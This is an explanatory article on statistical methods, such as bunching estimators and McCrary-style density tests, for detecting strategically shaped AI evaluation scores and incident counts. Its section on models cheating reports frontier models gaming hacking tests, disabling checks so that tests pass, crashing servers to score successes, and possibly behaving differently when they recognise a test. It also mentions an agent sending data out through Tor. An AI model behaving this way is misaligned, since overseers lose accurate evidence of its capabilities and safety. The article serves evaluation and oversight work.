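# Detecting strategic reporting of AI evaluation results and incident counts

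## What AI developers report and how the numbers can be shaped

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous behaviour and publish the results themselves. They also decide which mishaps with their own systems to record as incidents, and which of those to make public. These numbers often affect whether a company may sell a model, whether it must report an event to a regulator, or how it looks next to its rivals. Strategic reporting means choosing, classifying, timing or altering a reported number because of such consequences. Statisticians have searched for it in hospital records, exam marks and accident statistics, and some of their tests might also work on AI developers' numbers.

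Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if it refuses at least 90% of dangerous requests. The model refuses 890 of 1,000 such requests in testing, so it fails by one percentage point. This example is invented, but xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, set itself a very similar condition for deployment, requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal test.

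### Scores and incident counts

Developers publish evaluation scores mostly in system cards, the documents that report test results for a model they release. A score can be a model's refusal rate, the share of hacking tasks it solves, or how often it lies under pressure. Developers do not always want a high score. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve companies' policies all include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A high score on a test of weapons knowledge may therefore require the developer to spend time and money on safeguards.

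An incident count depends on somebody noticing each event, deciding that it is an incident, and giving it a severity and a date. The event might be an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) breaking into a computer outside its task, or a customer using a model in an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned of one incident in its own tests because security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through the Tor anonymity network. Without that monitoring, AISI might have missed it. Classification matters as much as detection. For example, xAI (2026) undertakes to send its incident reports to authorities when the law makes them reportable. Developers also disclose some incidents privately. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, and METR's public account outlines a few of them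 without giving a count.

Regulators, customers, journalists and outside researchers all read these figures. Most of them see only the final number.

### Four ways past a threshold

The most obvious thing the developer with the 89% score can do is improve the system just enough. Staff train the model for another week, test it again, get 90.4% and stop. Nobody has lied, and the model is probably a little safer. How much safer depends on what the extra training taught it. If the model learned to spot the kind of request on the test list and little else, the score is accurate but the gain is small. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of performance targets in England's public health service, use the phrase "hitting the target and missing the point" for this. They report that some English hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period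 in which officials measured emergency waiting times. The waits the hospitals reported for that period may well have been accurate.

The developer can also select a run, a metric or a test setup. If each run uses 1,000 freshly drawn requests, a model with a true refusal rate of 89% will still reach 90% by luck in about one run out of six. Five runs give it roughly a 60% chance of reaching 90% at least once. Staff can also reread the 110 requests that the model answered in a run that scored 89% and decide that 12 of them were never really dangerous, which leaves 890 refusals in 988 requests, or 90.1%. The test setup offers even more room to shape the result, especially when a low score is convenient, as in a test of hacking ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that effort spent on adapting an agent to a task can raise its performance, and that a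 pass rate alone doesn't show what more effort would have achieved. A developer can therefore get a reassuringly low score by putting little work into the test.

Whether selecting results is dishonest depends on the reason for it and whether it is disclosed. Rerunning a test because the first run had a software fault is good practice, and so is removing a badly written question under a rule fixed in advance. Running a test five times and publishing the best result without mentioning the other four is deceptive, even if the published run is described accurately. Leaving a result out is also selection. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complained that xAI did not say whether it had met its own 1-in-20 condition. It also objected to how xAI handled a coding model's results on an honesty test. xAI had said the results were not a serious concern because it did not expect people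 to use the model as a general assistant. The company gave this reason openly, so readers could at least challenge it.

Companies that want to lower an incident count usually reclassify or delay an event. A company might log an agent's break-in as a fault in the test environment, or date it to the day the investigation closed if that day falls in the next reporting period. English hospitals had a target that emergency patients must be in a bed within 12 hours of admission, and Bevan and Hood describe how some met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. Some reclassifications, probably many, are honest, because the first label on an incident is often a guess. The count becomes biased when staff make only the corrections that lower it.

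Finally, the developer can falsify its numbers, which is dishonest under any reading of the rules. For example, it can report 90% when the test gave 89%, or delete an incident from the log.

All of these can produce the same line in a system card, a refusal rate of 90% or a little more. Bevan and Hood describe the general problem for officials who see that an organisation has apparently met its target. Performance may be good everywhere, or only where somebody measures it. The organisation may have met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or missed the target and hidden the failure by manipulating data. The officials could choose between these explanations if they knew how many organisations were "honest triers", who do their best and leave the data alone, and how many were gamers, but they usually don't know.

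More data does not always show whether an improved number reflects a real change or a change in reporting. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* looked at flu vaccination among hospital staff in England after the health service began to pay hospitals for reaching a target rate. Recorded uptake more than doubled, and there was a statistically detectable jump in the number of hospitals at the target. The study could not rule out either of two explanations, that hospitals had vaccinated more people or that they had begun to report vaccinations they were already giving.

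### When the model cheats

Current models can also distort a test themselves, without any help from the developer. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, writes that a machine-learning system will cheat if cheating is the most effective way to solve the problem it faces. Reiter treats this separately from the perverse incentives of the people who report the scores. Only people can be guilty of strategic reporting, but a developer that reports its scores honestly may still publish a wrong number because the model cheated.

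The best recent figures come from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), which covered tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters, a "flag", by hacking into a simulated computer system. AISI counted as cheating any attempt to reach the goal by a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive. An automated monitor read the record of each run and found attempts by all five models in the analysis. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, since they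 described it as wrong less than half the time.

Many of these attempts fail. AISI also has staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted successes instead. It built its own transcript-reading tool, ran it over logs from older evaluations and had people check every successful case it found. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the share of logs in which a model got a passing result by cheating, again as a lower bound:

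| Test | What the model did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for flags and solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacking known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

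The last figure is high partly because some tasks had loopholes that several models found. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to send a carefully built request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data. The server stopped responding, and the automatic scorer recorded a success. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. Every model it checked for guessing Cybench flags had tried it on at least one puzzle, and none guessed correctly.

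Loopholes that affect only a few percent of runs can move a score across a threshold. Suppose a score of 50% on a set of attack tasks would trigger extra safeguards, and a developer truthfully reports that its model solved 52%. If 4.8% of all runs passed only through a loophole, the figure without them is 47.2%, so the model crossed the threshold only with the loophole's help. The same error would benefit a company that wanted to advertise its model's skill. CAISI's *Background* on the problem cites a larger effect from the evaluation company Scale AI, whose models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks with their answers. In CAISI's view, whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule doesn't affect the score's validity, because either way the test has measured something other than what its designers wanted.

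Refusal rates can also be misleading if a model can recognise a test environment. xAI's 2025 framework warns that such a model may change its behaviour, intentionally or not. It could then refuse 91% of dangerous requests in the laboratory but fewer after release, and the system card would still report the laboratory result correctly.

When a model cheats on an evaluation, the developer must also choose how to score the cheating attempts, and that choice can change the result greatly, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave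 more than 270 hours. METR published all three results and considered none of them robust. A developer that calculated all three but published only the one it preferred would be reporting a real measurement selectively.

### Reading a histogram

One score of 90% reveals little about how it came about. A large collection of scores can reveal more, because shaping may leave a pattern around the threshold. Take 42 invented refusal rates, each for a different model, all subject to the 90% rule:

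| Reported refusal rate | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 86 to under 87% | ■■■■ 4 |
| 87 to under 88% | ■■■■■ 5 |
| 88 to under 89% | ■■■■■■ 6 |
| 89 to under 90% | ■■ 2 |
| 90 to under 91% | ■■■■■■■■■■ 10 |
| 91 to under 92% | ■■■■■■ 6 |
| 92 to under 93% | ■■■■■ 5 |
| 93 to under 94% | ■■■■ 4 |

This histogram shows the number of observations in each interval. The threshold, the value at which the consequences change, is 90%. Density is the share of observations per percentage point. It is about 0.24 in the one-point interval above the threshold, which contains 10 of the 42 models, and 0.05 just below.

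A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption of no effect that the data may contradict. Here the natural null hypothesis is that the density of scores does not jump at 90%. If the density is also roughly flat between 89% and 91%, each of the 12 scores in that range is about as likely to lie above 90% as below it, like a toss of a fair coin. The chance of 10 or more heads in 12 tosses is (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096, or about 0.019. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, and by that convention these 42 scores show a jump.

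The p-value is calculated by assuming there is no jump, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. It would therefore be wrong to read it as a 1.9% chance that the developers are honest. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. Even a real jump would not prove dishonesty, because developers that trained their models until they just passed would also produce one.

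A test can also fail to detect shaping that has occurred. Its power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose developers shift half of the scores that would have landed just below 90% to just above it, so that three quarters of the scores near this threshold are above it. With 12 scores near the threshold, at least 10 must be above it for a p-value under 0.05, which happens only 39% of the time. With 48 scores, the power rises above 90%. With four, the test can't reach a p-value under 0.05, because even if all four are above the threshold, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625.

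## How shaped reports produce a spike and a gap at a threshold

The 42 invented refusal rates had too many scores just above 90% and too few just below it. A small model of the reporter's choice explains why this spike and gap appear together, and predicts the gap's width and the number of scores in the spike. Tax economists use similar reasoning to estimate how many people moved their reported income across a threshold.

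### A model of the choice

Let x be the score a developer would report if nothing depended on it, and r the score it does report. The developer gains B if r is at least the threshold c, but incurs a penalty of k(r − x)² for moving the report away from x, where k sets the size of the penalty. The penalty might be staff time, the risk of exposure or a bad conscience. Because the distance is squared, a two-point move carries four times the penalty of a one-point move. That seems plausible for misreporting, since it is much harder to find excuses for dozens of answers than to reread a few generously.

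A developer whose true score x is at least c reports it unchanged. A developer below c can report x, which is worth 0, or report c, which is worth B − k(c − x)². It has no reason to report more than c, because that would increase the subtracted term without increasing B. So it reports c when B is larger than k(c − x)², that is, when x is within √(B/k) of the threshold.

With c = 90, B = 1 and k = 0.25, √(B/k) is 2, so every developer with a true score between 88 and 90 reports 90. A developer at 89 gains 1 by reporting 90 and loses 0.25 for exaggerating, a net gain of 0.75. If it reported 91, it would lose 1, which would cancel the gain. A developer at 87 would lose 2.25 by reporting 90, more than the 1 it would gain, so it reports 87.

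Now suppose that 30 developers have true scores in each one-point interval. The 60 between 88 and 90 all move. If a third of them cannot or will not, 40 move and 20 stay in the gap:

| Reported score | No threshold | Everyone in range moves | A third stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 to under 88 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 88 to under 89 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 89 to under 90 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 90 to under 91 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
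| 91 to under 92 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The "no threshold" column shows the counterfactual density, which is the density if nothing depended on the threshold. Bunching is the excess over that density on the favourable side, here 60 or 40 scores. The gap, or missing mass, is the shortfall on the other side. Some developers stay on that side because an automatic scorer leaves them no room for judgement. Others stay because they are honest, which the model can represent as a fixed cost, larger than B, for any misreporting.

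The width of the gap depends on the ratio of B to k. If B rises to 4, the gap doubles to four points and 120 developers have a reason to move. A wide gap may therefore mean that developers gain a lot by moving or that moving is easy, and an analyst can't tell which from the histogram.

The spike and gap are less sharp in real histograms. If k differs between developers, the gap is deepest just below the threshold and fades further down. If staff can't hit 90% exactly, or think 90.0% looks suspicious, the spike spreads over the next percentage point or two.

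A ceiling on incidents also produces a spike at the threshold, but the gap is above it. Suppose a company benefits if it reports at most 10 incidents per million hours of use, with the same B and k. Companies with true rates between 10 and 12 report 10. The ceilings that Chinese authorities have set on accidental deaths create this kind of incentive.

The model does not assume that developers lie. If a developer trains its AI system until it just passes, k is the cost of the extra training.

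### Kinks and notches

The method for measuring this pattern comes from research on income tax. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (Lu, Wang and Xie, 2024) credits Saez (2010) and Chetty and co-authors (2011) with developing it for kinks, and Kleven and Waseem for notches. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) defines a kink as a break in the slope of the choices open to a person and a notch as a break in their level.

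A hypothetical income tax shows the difference between a kink and a notch. At a kink, the rate might rise from 10% to 20%, but only on income above 100,000 rupees, so earning one rupee over the limit adds 0.2 rupees to the bill. At a notch, the rate might rise from 10% to 11% on the whole income, so the same extra rupee adds about 1,000 rupees. A rule that a model may go on sale only at 90% or above is a notch, because the whole consequence takes effect at the threshold.

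*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied a tax of this type in Pakistan, using the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return between 2006 and 2008. Self-employed people bunched sharply below every notch and left missing mass above it. Wage earners did the same on a smaller scale. An ordinary kink, where the marginal tax rate rises, produces only a spike, so the missing mass at a notch gives researchers additional evidence.

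Kleven and Waseem used the gap to measure how many people fail to respond. Just above a notch is a range of incomes where a person could take home more by working less and earning slightly less. Nobody who understood the tax and could adjust their income should be there. Yet about 90% of the wage earners in these ranges, and 50 to 80% of the self-employed, had not responded to the notch. They divided the observed bunching by the share who did respond, and concluded that bunching among wage earners would be ten times larger if everyone understood the tax and could adjust their income.

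In the invented example, 20 of the 60 developers stayed in the gap, so the same correction gives 40 ÷ (2/3) = 60. The correction is harder to justify for test scores, because a developer that stays at 89% may simply be honest, whereas a taxpayer who stays just above a notch loses money for no reason. The corrected figure would include that honest developer among those that wanted to move.

The Pakistani records also gave some idea of how much of the bunching was real, which could not be worked out from the histogram of taxable income alone. Employers report wages separately, and evasion tends to be very low on income that somebody else reports. Kleven and Waseem compared bunching in these reports with bunching in taxable income and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings.

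### Estimating how many moved

In the invented example the counterfactual is known. With real data researchers have to estimate it, and the usual procedure, called a bunching estimator, goes like this:

1. Sort the reports into narrow bins and count them. The quantity that researchers compare with the threshold, here the score, is the running variable. Kleven and Waseem used bins of 100 rupees.
2. Choose a window around the threshold that contains every report that might have moved, on both sides.
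3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window.
4. Extend the curve across the window. Its values there are the estimated counterfactual.
5. Subtract. On the favourable side, observed minus counterfactual counts give the excess mass. On the unfavourable side, counterfactual minus observed counts give the missing mass.
6. Compare the two totals. If people only moved across the threshold, they should be equal.
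7. Estimate the error by a bootstrap, which means repeating the calculation on many artificial data sets made from the real one.

Researchers usually do steps 3 and 4 in a single regression. If n is the count in a bin and s is the bin's score, they fit

n = b₀ + b₁s + b₂s² + … + b_q s^q + d + e

where q is the order of the polynomial, e is the error, and d is a separate adjustment for each bin inside the window and zero for every bin outside it. Because each bin in the window has its own adjustment, the equation fits those bins perfectly and they have no influence on the curve. Dropping d from the fitted equation leaves the counterfactual. In the example where a third of developers stay, the curve is a flat line at 30. The excess is 70 − 30 = 40 and the missing mass is (30 − 10) + (30 − 10) = 40, so the totals balance.

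For the bootstrap, researchers draw at random, with replacement, from the errors left over from the fit and add them to the fitted counts to make a new histogram. They repeat this many times, estimate bunching on each new histogram, and use the standard deviation of those estimates as the standard error.

The choice of window can matter a lot. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) applied the estimator to England's rule that emergency patients should wait no more than four hours, using ten-minute bins and a polynomial of order 10. It started the window at 180 minutes, where the distribution visibly changed, and moved the upper end until the excess and missing mass were equal, at 400 minutes. Chetty and co-authors had instead adjusted the counterfactual curve on one side of a kink until the totals agreed. Both methods are reasonable, but because they force the totals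 to balance, the balance is not evidence that the counterfactual was well chosen.

The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, an introduction for researchers, explains that the estimator assumes people move in only one direction and only within the window, and that the counterfactual is smooth enough to extend from the data outside the window. Movement outside the window can spoil the estimate. At a tax kink, for example, everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, faces the higher rate on additional income and may cut back. Lu and colleagues point out that these responses distort the counts used to fit the curve.

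Withheld scores would cause a different problem for anyone applying the method to AI developers. Suppose that 40 of the 60 developers in the gap withhold their results and nobody moves a score. The histogram then has a missing mass of 40 and no spike. A researcher who averaged the missing mass and the size of the spike would conclude that 20 developers had moved their scores, when none had. Kleven and Waseem considered a similar possibility, that some people stop working because of a notch, and judged it unimportant for the fairly small tax increases in Pakistan. Withholding may matter more for AI developers, because leaving a failed safety test out of a system card is surely easier than giving up a job.

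### The counterfactual is an assumption

The main objection to the method concerns step 4. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that the data contain no information about what the density inside the window would have been. They study the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. Many people may be at a kink because they respond strongly to tax, or because many would have wanted an income in that region anyway, so the amount of bunching gives one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the density. They prove that for any observed distribution of incomes with bunching at a kink, and any positive elasticity, some distribution of preferences fits the data exactly.

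Fitting a polynomial selects one of these possibilities. Blomquist and colleagues call this extrapolation, because a curve that fits well outside the window may be wrong inside it. Defenders of the method reply that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Blomquist and colleagues consider this circular, because the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity, which the researcher is trying to estimate.

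The same difficulty arises with the invented scores. When a third of developers stay, the three intervals from 88 to 91 contain 10, 10 and 70 scores. Without the threshold, the counts might have been 30, 30 and 30, which would mean 40 developers moved, or they might have been the same 10, 10 and 70. A real cluster just above 90 could form if several companies built on the same open model, or if a test contained a group of questions that nearly every model gets wrong.

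One reply is to replace the single curve with a range. Suppose a researcher assumes only that each of the three intervals would have held between 15 and 45 scores without shaping. There are 90 scores in total, so the two intervals below the threshold would together have held 45 to 75. They now hold 20, so between 25 and 55 developers moved. To conclude that nobody moved, the researcher would have to accept that an interval of 70 scores could occur next to one of 10 without shaping.

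Bounds like these can become too wide to be useful. Blomquist and colleagues calculated them for married couples' US tax returns from the 1960s, at a kink where the tax rate rose from 0 to 16%. They assumed that the density of preferences inside the window stayed between its values at the two edges, and compared the results with those of the two standard methods:

| Window around the kink | Elasticity, Saez's method | Elasticity, method of Chetty and co-authors | Lower bound | Upper bound |
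|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| ± $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.385 |
| ± $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.908 |
| ± $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 | 1.516 |

A frequently cited benchmark from other methods is about 0.4. With the widest window, the bounds range from no response to nearly four times that benchmark. The standard estimates also increase as the window widens, about fourfold for Saez's method and threefold for the other.

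The objection matters less for detecting strategic reporting than for tax policy, because an investigator may only need to know whether anyone responded, while a finance ministry needs to know the size of the response. Blomquist and colleagues accept that a positive share of people exactly at a kink shows that some respond, provided that preferences are continuously distributed. Formal tests for a jump, which the next section covers, also avoid estimating the size of the response. But the continuity assumption can fail for test scores, which often come in steps and may pile up at some values for mechanical reasons.

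Researchers commonly report how their estimates change with the window and the order of the polynomial. This reveals results that depend heavily on those choices, but every version still relies on the assumption that the true distribution is smooth. Researchers can also run a placebo test by applying the same estimator where no incentive exists, such as at 87% when the rule concerns 90%. If the estimator finds bunching there too, it is picking up something other than a response to the incentive.

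It is better still to compare with people or periods without the incentive. Gruber and colleagues note that waiting times at a major US hospital have no spike at four hours, though they warn that American emergency departments differ too much from English ones to be a natural comparison. In Pakistan, a 2008 reform let wage earners choose an alternative tax schedule, which in effect removed the notches. Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching and the missing mass at the old thresholds then disappeared. A comparison over time also requires assuming that the underlying distribution stayed the same when the rule changed, but this is usually much easier to defend than an assumption about the exact shape of an unobserved curve.

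### The New York Regents exams

A school marking its own students' exams may be the closest analogy to a developer marking its own model's answers. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studies New York's Regents exams, which high-school students take in five core subjects, with scores from 0 to 100. The important pass marks were 55, which was enough for the lowest diploma in older cohorts, and 65, which the more prestigious Regents diploma required. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions. In maths and science, the rules required a second marking of any paper that scored between 60 and 64, and principals could order one for scores between 50 and 54. A developer that rereads its model's answers only after a narrow failure follows much the same rule.

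Dee and colleagues had data on 1,629,910 core exams taken by 514,632 New York City students between the 2003–04 and 2009–10 school years. They used only each student's first attempt at a subject. If students retake an exam until they pass, scores will pile up above the pass mark even if every teacher marks fairly. Test results will pile up above a threshold in the same way if developers rerun a test until the result is good enough.

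The researchers also had to correct for spikes with an innocent cause. A conversion chart turns the points on each paper into a final score, and sometimes two point totals convert to the same score. On a biology exam in June 2004, 1,820 students scored 77, while 915 scored 76 and 917 scored 78. Nothing important depended on a score of 77. The spike appeared because two point totals converted to that score, so the researchers divided the count by two.

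They used the marking rules to set the window, so they didn't have to choose it by eye. It began at 50 for the lower pass mark and at 60 for the higher one, and ended at the highest score a failing paper could reach if a teacher awarded one more point on an open question. They fitted a sixth-degree polynomial because a standard measure of fit improved up to the sixth degree and got worse at the seventh. The missing and excess mass were similar in size even though the method didn't force them to match, so they averaged the two.

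The researchers estimate that teachers inflated 5.7% of all core exams to reach a pass mark. Among exams in the range where a teacher could change the result, the share was 43.9%. The standard errors are small, at 0.02 and 0.13 percentage points, but they come from a bootstrap with 200 repetitions and mainly describe scatter around the curve. The estimates also cover only the extra inflation near the pass marks. If teachers had been equally generous to everyone, the whole distribution would have shifted and the method would not have detected any inflation. The researchers also could not identify which individual papers teachers had raised.

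Some of the best evidence that teachers adjusted scores is the shape of the spikes. In maths and science, where teachers could usually add partial credit until a paper just passed, almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one extra point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, for example from 63 to 67, so the excess was spread over several scores. Students could not have aimed for these scores because only the teachers marking the exams had the conversion charts.

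The distribution of scores suggests that the second marking did more than correct honest mistakes. Correcting honest mistakes should have lowered some scores as well as raised others, leaving extra scores just below the range as well as above it. Dee and colleagues found that the distribution was smooth just below 50. They add that a teacher who corrects only the mistakes that hurt a student, and stops at the pass mark, is still doing what they call manipulation.

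Teachers inflated scores even without pressure on their schools. In 2001 and 2002, before New York held schools accountable for these results, they inflated 60.0% of the exams in range, compared with 42.4% between 2008 and 2010. In an experiment that tied teachers' pay partly to exam results, the rate was 41.3% in schools with the bonus and 44.2% in schools without it. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. In the model's terms, B was real but didn't come from any official reward. An investigator who had examined only the schools under the most pressure would have missed much of the inflation.

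How hard it was to change a score also seems to have mattered. A chemistry exam in June 2001 was entirely multiple choice, so a teacher would have had to change or fill in a student's answers to raise the score. The distribution of scores still had jumps at both pass marks, but they were smaller than on similar exams with open questions.

The rules then changed in stages. In May 2011 the state ordered schools to stop rescoring papers that had narrowly failed. In June 2012, 164 of the city's high schools joined a pilot scheme in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. These are the estimated shares of in-range exams that teachers inflated around the 65 mark:

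| June exams | Rules | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Local marking, with rescoring | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Local marking, no rescoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.44% | 12.3% |

The 0.44% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By June 2013 every school used central marking, and manipulation appears to have vanished altogether.

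These changes strongly answer the objection about the counterfactual. If the spike at 65 had reflected what students knew, it should not have shrunk so much in one year, or disappeared the next year only in the schools that had changed who marked the exams. A placebo comparison supports the same conclusion. The state's maths and English tests for younger pupils also had high stakes and fixed pass marks, but the state marked them centrally, and the distribution of their scores was smooth around the pass marks.

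The fall in 2011 is harder to attribute to the rescoring ban alone, because the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* had both published analyses of the suspicious scores that February, and teachers may have become more careful as a result. The publicity can't easily explain the difference in 2012, since all the schools had been exposed to it and city officials said they had not selected particular schools for the pilot. Dee and colleagues do not claim that central marking would have been enough by itself, because no school tried it while rescoring was still allowed.

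## Testing whether a distribution jumps at a threshold

The bunching estimator depends on a guess about the counterfactual density across a whole window. A density discontinuity test, also called a manipulation test, makes the weaker assumption that the counterfactual density doesn't jump at the threshold. It compares the density just above the threshold with the density just below.

Economists developed these tests to check regression discontinuity studies, which compare people just above a threshold with people just below it, as if they had been assigned to each side at random. A study of scholarships might compare students who narrowly qualified with students who narrowly missed out. The comparison can mislead if students can choose their side. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) illustrates the problem with a doctor who randomly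 assigns heart patients to waiting room A or B, planning to give everyone in A a statin and everyone in B a placebo. If the patients learn of the plan, those in B will move to A, leaving A unusually crowded. McCrary's test, published in a journal in 2008, checks for similar crowding on one side of a threshold.

### McCrary's test

McCrary first sorts the observations into a very fine histogram in which no bin straddles the threshold. He then smooths the histogram separately on each side by fitting a straight line to the heights of the bins within a bandwidth h of the threshold. Each bin gets a weight of 1 − d/h, where d is its distance from the threshold. The heights of the two lines at the threshold are the estimated densities f̂₊ (above) and f̂₋ (below).

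Fitting a line on each side of the threshold avoids two problems. Smoothing the whole histogram would blur any jump. An ordinary density estimate, which averages the observations around a point, is badly biased at the edge of the data because half of its window is empty.

The test compares the logarithms of the two heights:

θ̂ = ln f̂₊ − ln f̂₋

standard error of θ̂ = √[ (1/nh) × (24/5) × (1/f̂₊ + 1/f̂₋) ]

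where n is the number of observations. If there is no jump, θ̂ divided by its standard error follows roughly a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

In an invented example with 400 refusal rates, the estimated density is 0.12 per percentage point just above 90% and 0.06 just below, and the bandwidth is 3 points. Then θ̂ = ln(0.12/0.06) = 0.69, and its standard error is √[(4.8/1,200) × (8.33 + 16.67)] = 0.32. The ratio of θ̂ to its standard error is 2.19, which gives a p-value of 0.028. With only 100 refusal rates but the same densities and bandwidth, the standard error doubles to 0.63 and the p-value rises to 0.27.

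The choice of bandwidth matters a great deal, while the width of the bins has little effect if the bandwidth is more than about ten times as large. A wide bandwidth uses more observations, which reduces random error, but a straight line fitted to a long stretch of a curved density can misestimate its height at the threshold. McCrary simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each, all without a jump. Halving the automatic bandwidth cut the average error in θ̂ from −0.042 to −0.006 but raised its standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.26. Tests at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis in 4 to 7% of the data sets, which is close to the intended rate.

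McCrary thinks the best way to choose a bandwidth is to look at the graph, using an automatic rule as a guide, and to report how far the choice departs from the rule. For votes in the US House of Representatives, he used a bandwidth of 3 percentage points instead of the recommended 11.4 because the rule tends to miss features close to the threshold. His reason is sensible, but an analyst with this much freedom could also pick the bandwidth that makes a developer look guilty, so publishing results for several bandwidths is safer.

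McCrary applied the test to popular elections to the House and to roll-call votes in the House. He expected no jump in the elections at the point where the Democratic candidate wins, since voters can't easily coordinate to produce a narrow victory. In 16,917 elections between 1900 and 1990, θ̂ was −0.060 with a standard error of 0.108, which is consistent with no jump. In 35,052 roll-call votes between 1857 and 2004, θ̂ at 50% was 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079, so the estimated density was about 1.7 times as high just above the threshold as just below. In the unsmoothed histogram, bills were 2.6 times more likely to pass by one or two votes than to fail by one or two.

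This jump in the roll-call votes can occur even if every vote was counted correctly. House members vote in public and deal with each other repeatedly, so they can trade support across bills. The bills most likely to reach the floor are those that members expect to pass narrowly. A developer that ran its official safety test only when it expected a narrow pass would produce a similar jump, even if every score were accurate.

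### Removing the histogram

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, avoid the bins, so the analyst has to choose only the bandwidth. They start from the empirical distribution function, F̂(x), the share of observations at or below x. This function rises faster where observations are denser, so its slope is the density.

Of the 42 invented refusal rates in the first histogram, 25 are at or above 90%, and 10 of those lie in the first percentage point. The distribution function for that side therefore rises by 10/25 over one point, a slope of 0.40. Of the 17 rates below 90%, 2 lie in the last point, so the slope is 2/17, or 0.12. Each slope uses only the rates on its own side, so the analyst multiplies it by that side's share of all 42 rates. The densities are then 25/42 × 0.40 = 0.24 just above the threshold and 17/42 × 0.12 = 0.05 just below it, the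 same as in the histogram.

The real test fits a curve instead of measuring the rise over one point. On each side, Cattaneo and colleagues fit

F̂(x) ≈ b₀ + b₁(x − c) + b₂(x − c)² + … + b_p(x − c)^p

to the observations within the bandwidth of the threshold c, with more weight on the closer ones. The coefficient b₁ is the slope at the threshold, and therefore the estimated density f̂. The test statistic is the weighted difference divided by its standard error:

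T = [ (n₊/n) f̂₊ − (n₋/n) f̂₋ ] / √[ (n₊/n) × V̂₊/(nh₊) + (n₋/n) × V̂₋/(nh₋) ]

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of observations above and below the threshold, h₊ and h₋ are the bandwidths on each side, and V̂₊ and V̂₋ measure the random error in the two slopes. As in McCrary's test, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

To choose the bandwidth, Cattaneo and colleagues minimise the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For an estimate of the density at one point, the bias is approximately h^p × B, where B depends on how sharply the density curves, and the variance is V/(nh). The sum is smallest at

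h = [ V / (2pB²n) ]^(1/(2p+1))

They recommend p = 2, a quadratic, because higher orders tend to behave erratically near the edge of the data. The bandwidth then shrinks slowly as the sample grows, halving only when there are 32 times as many observations.

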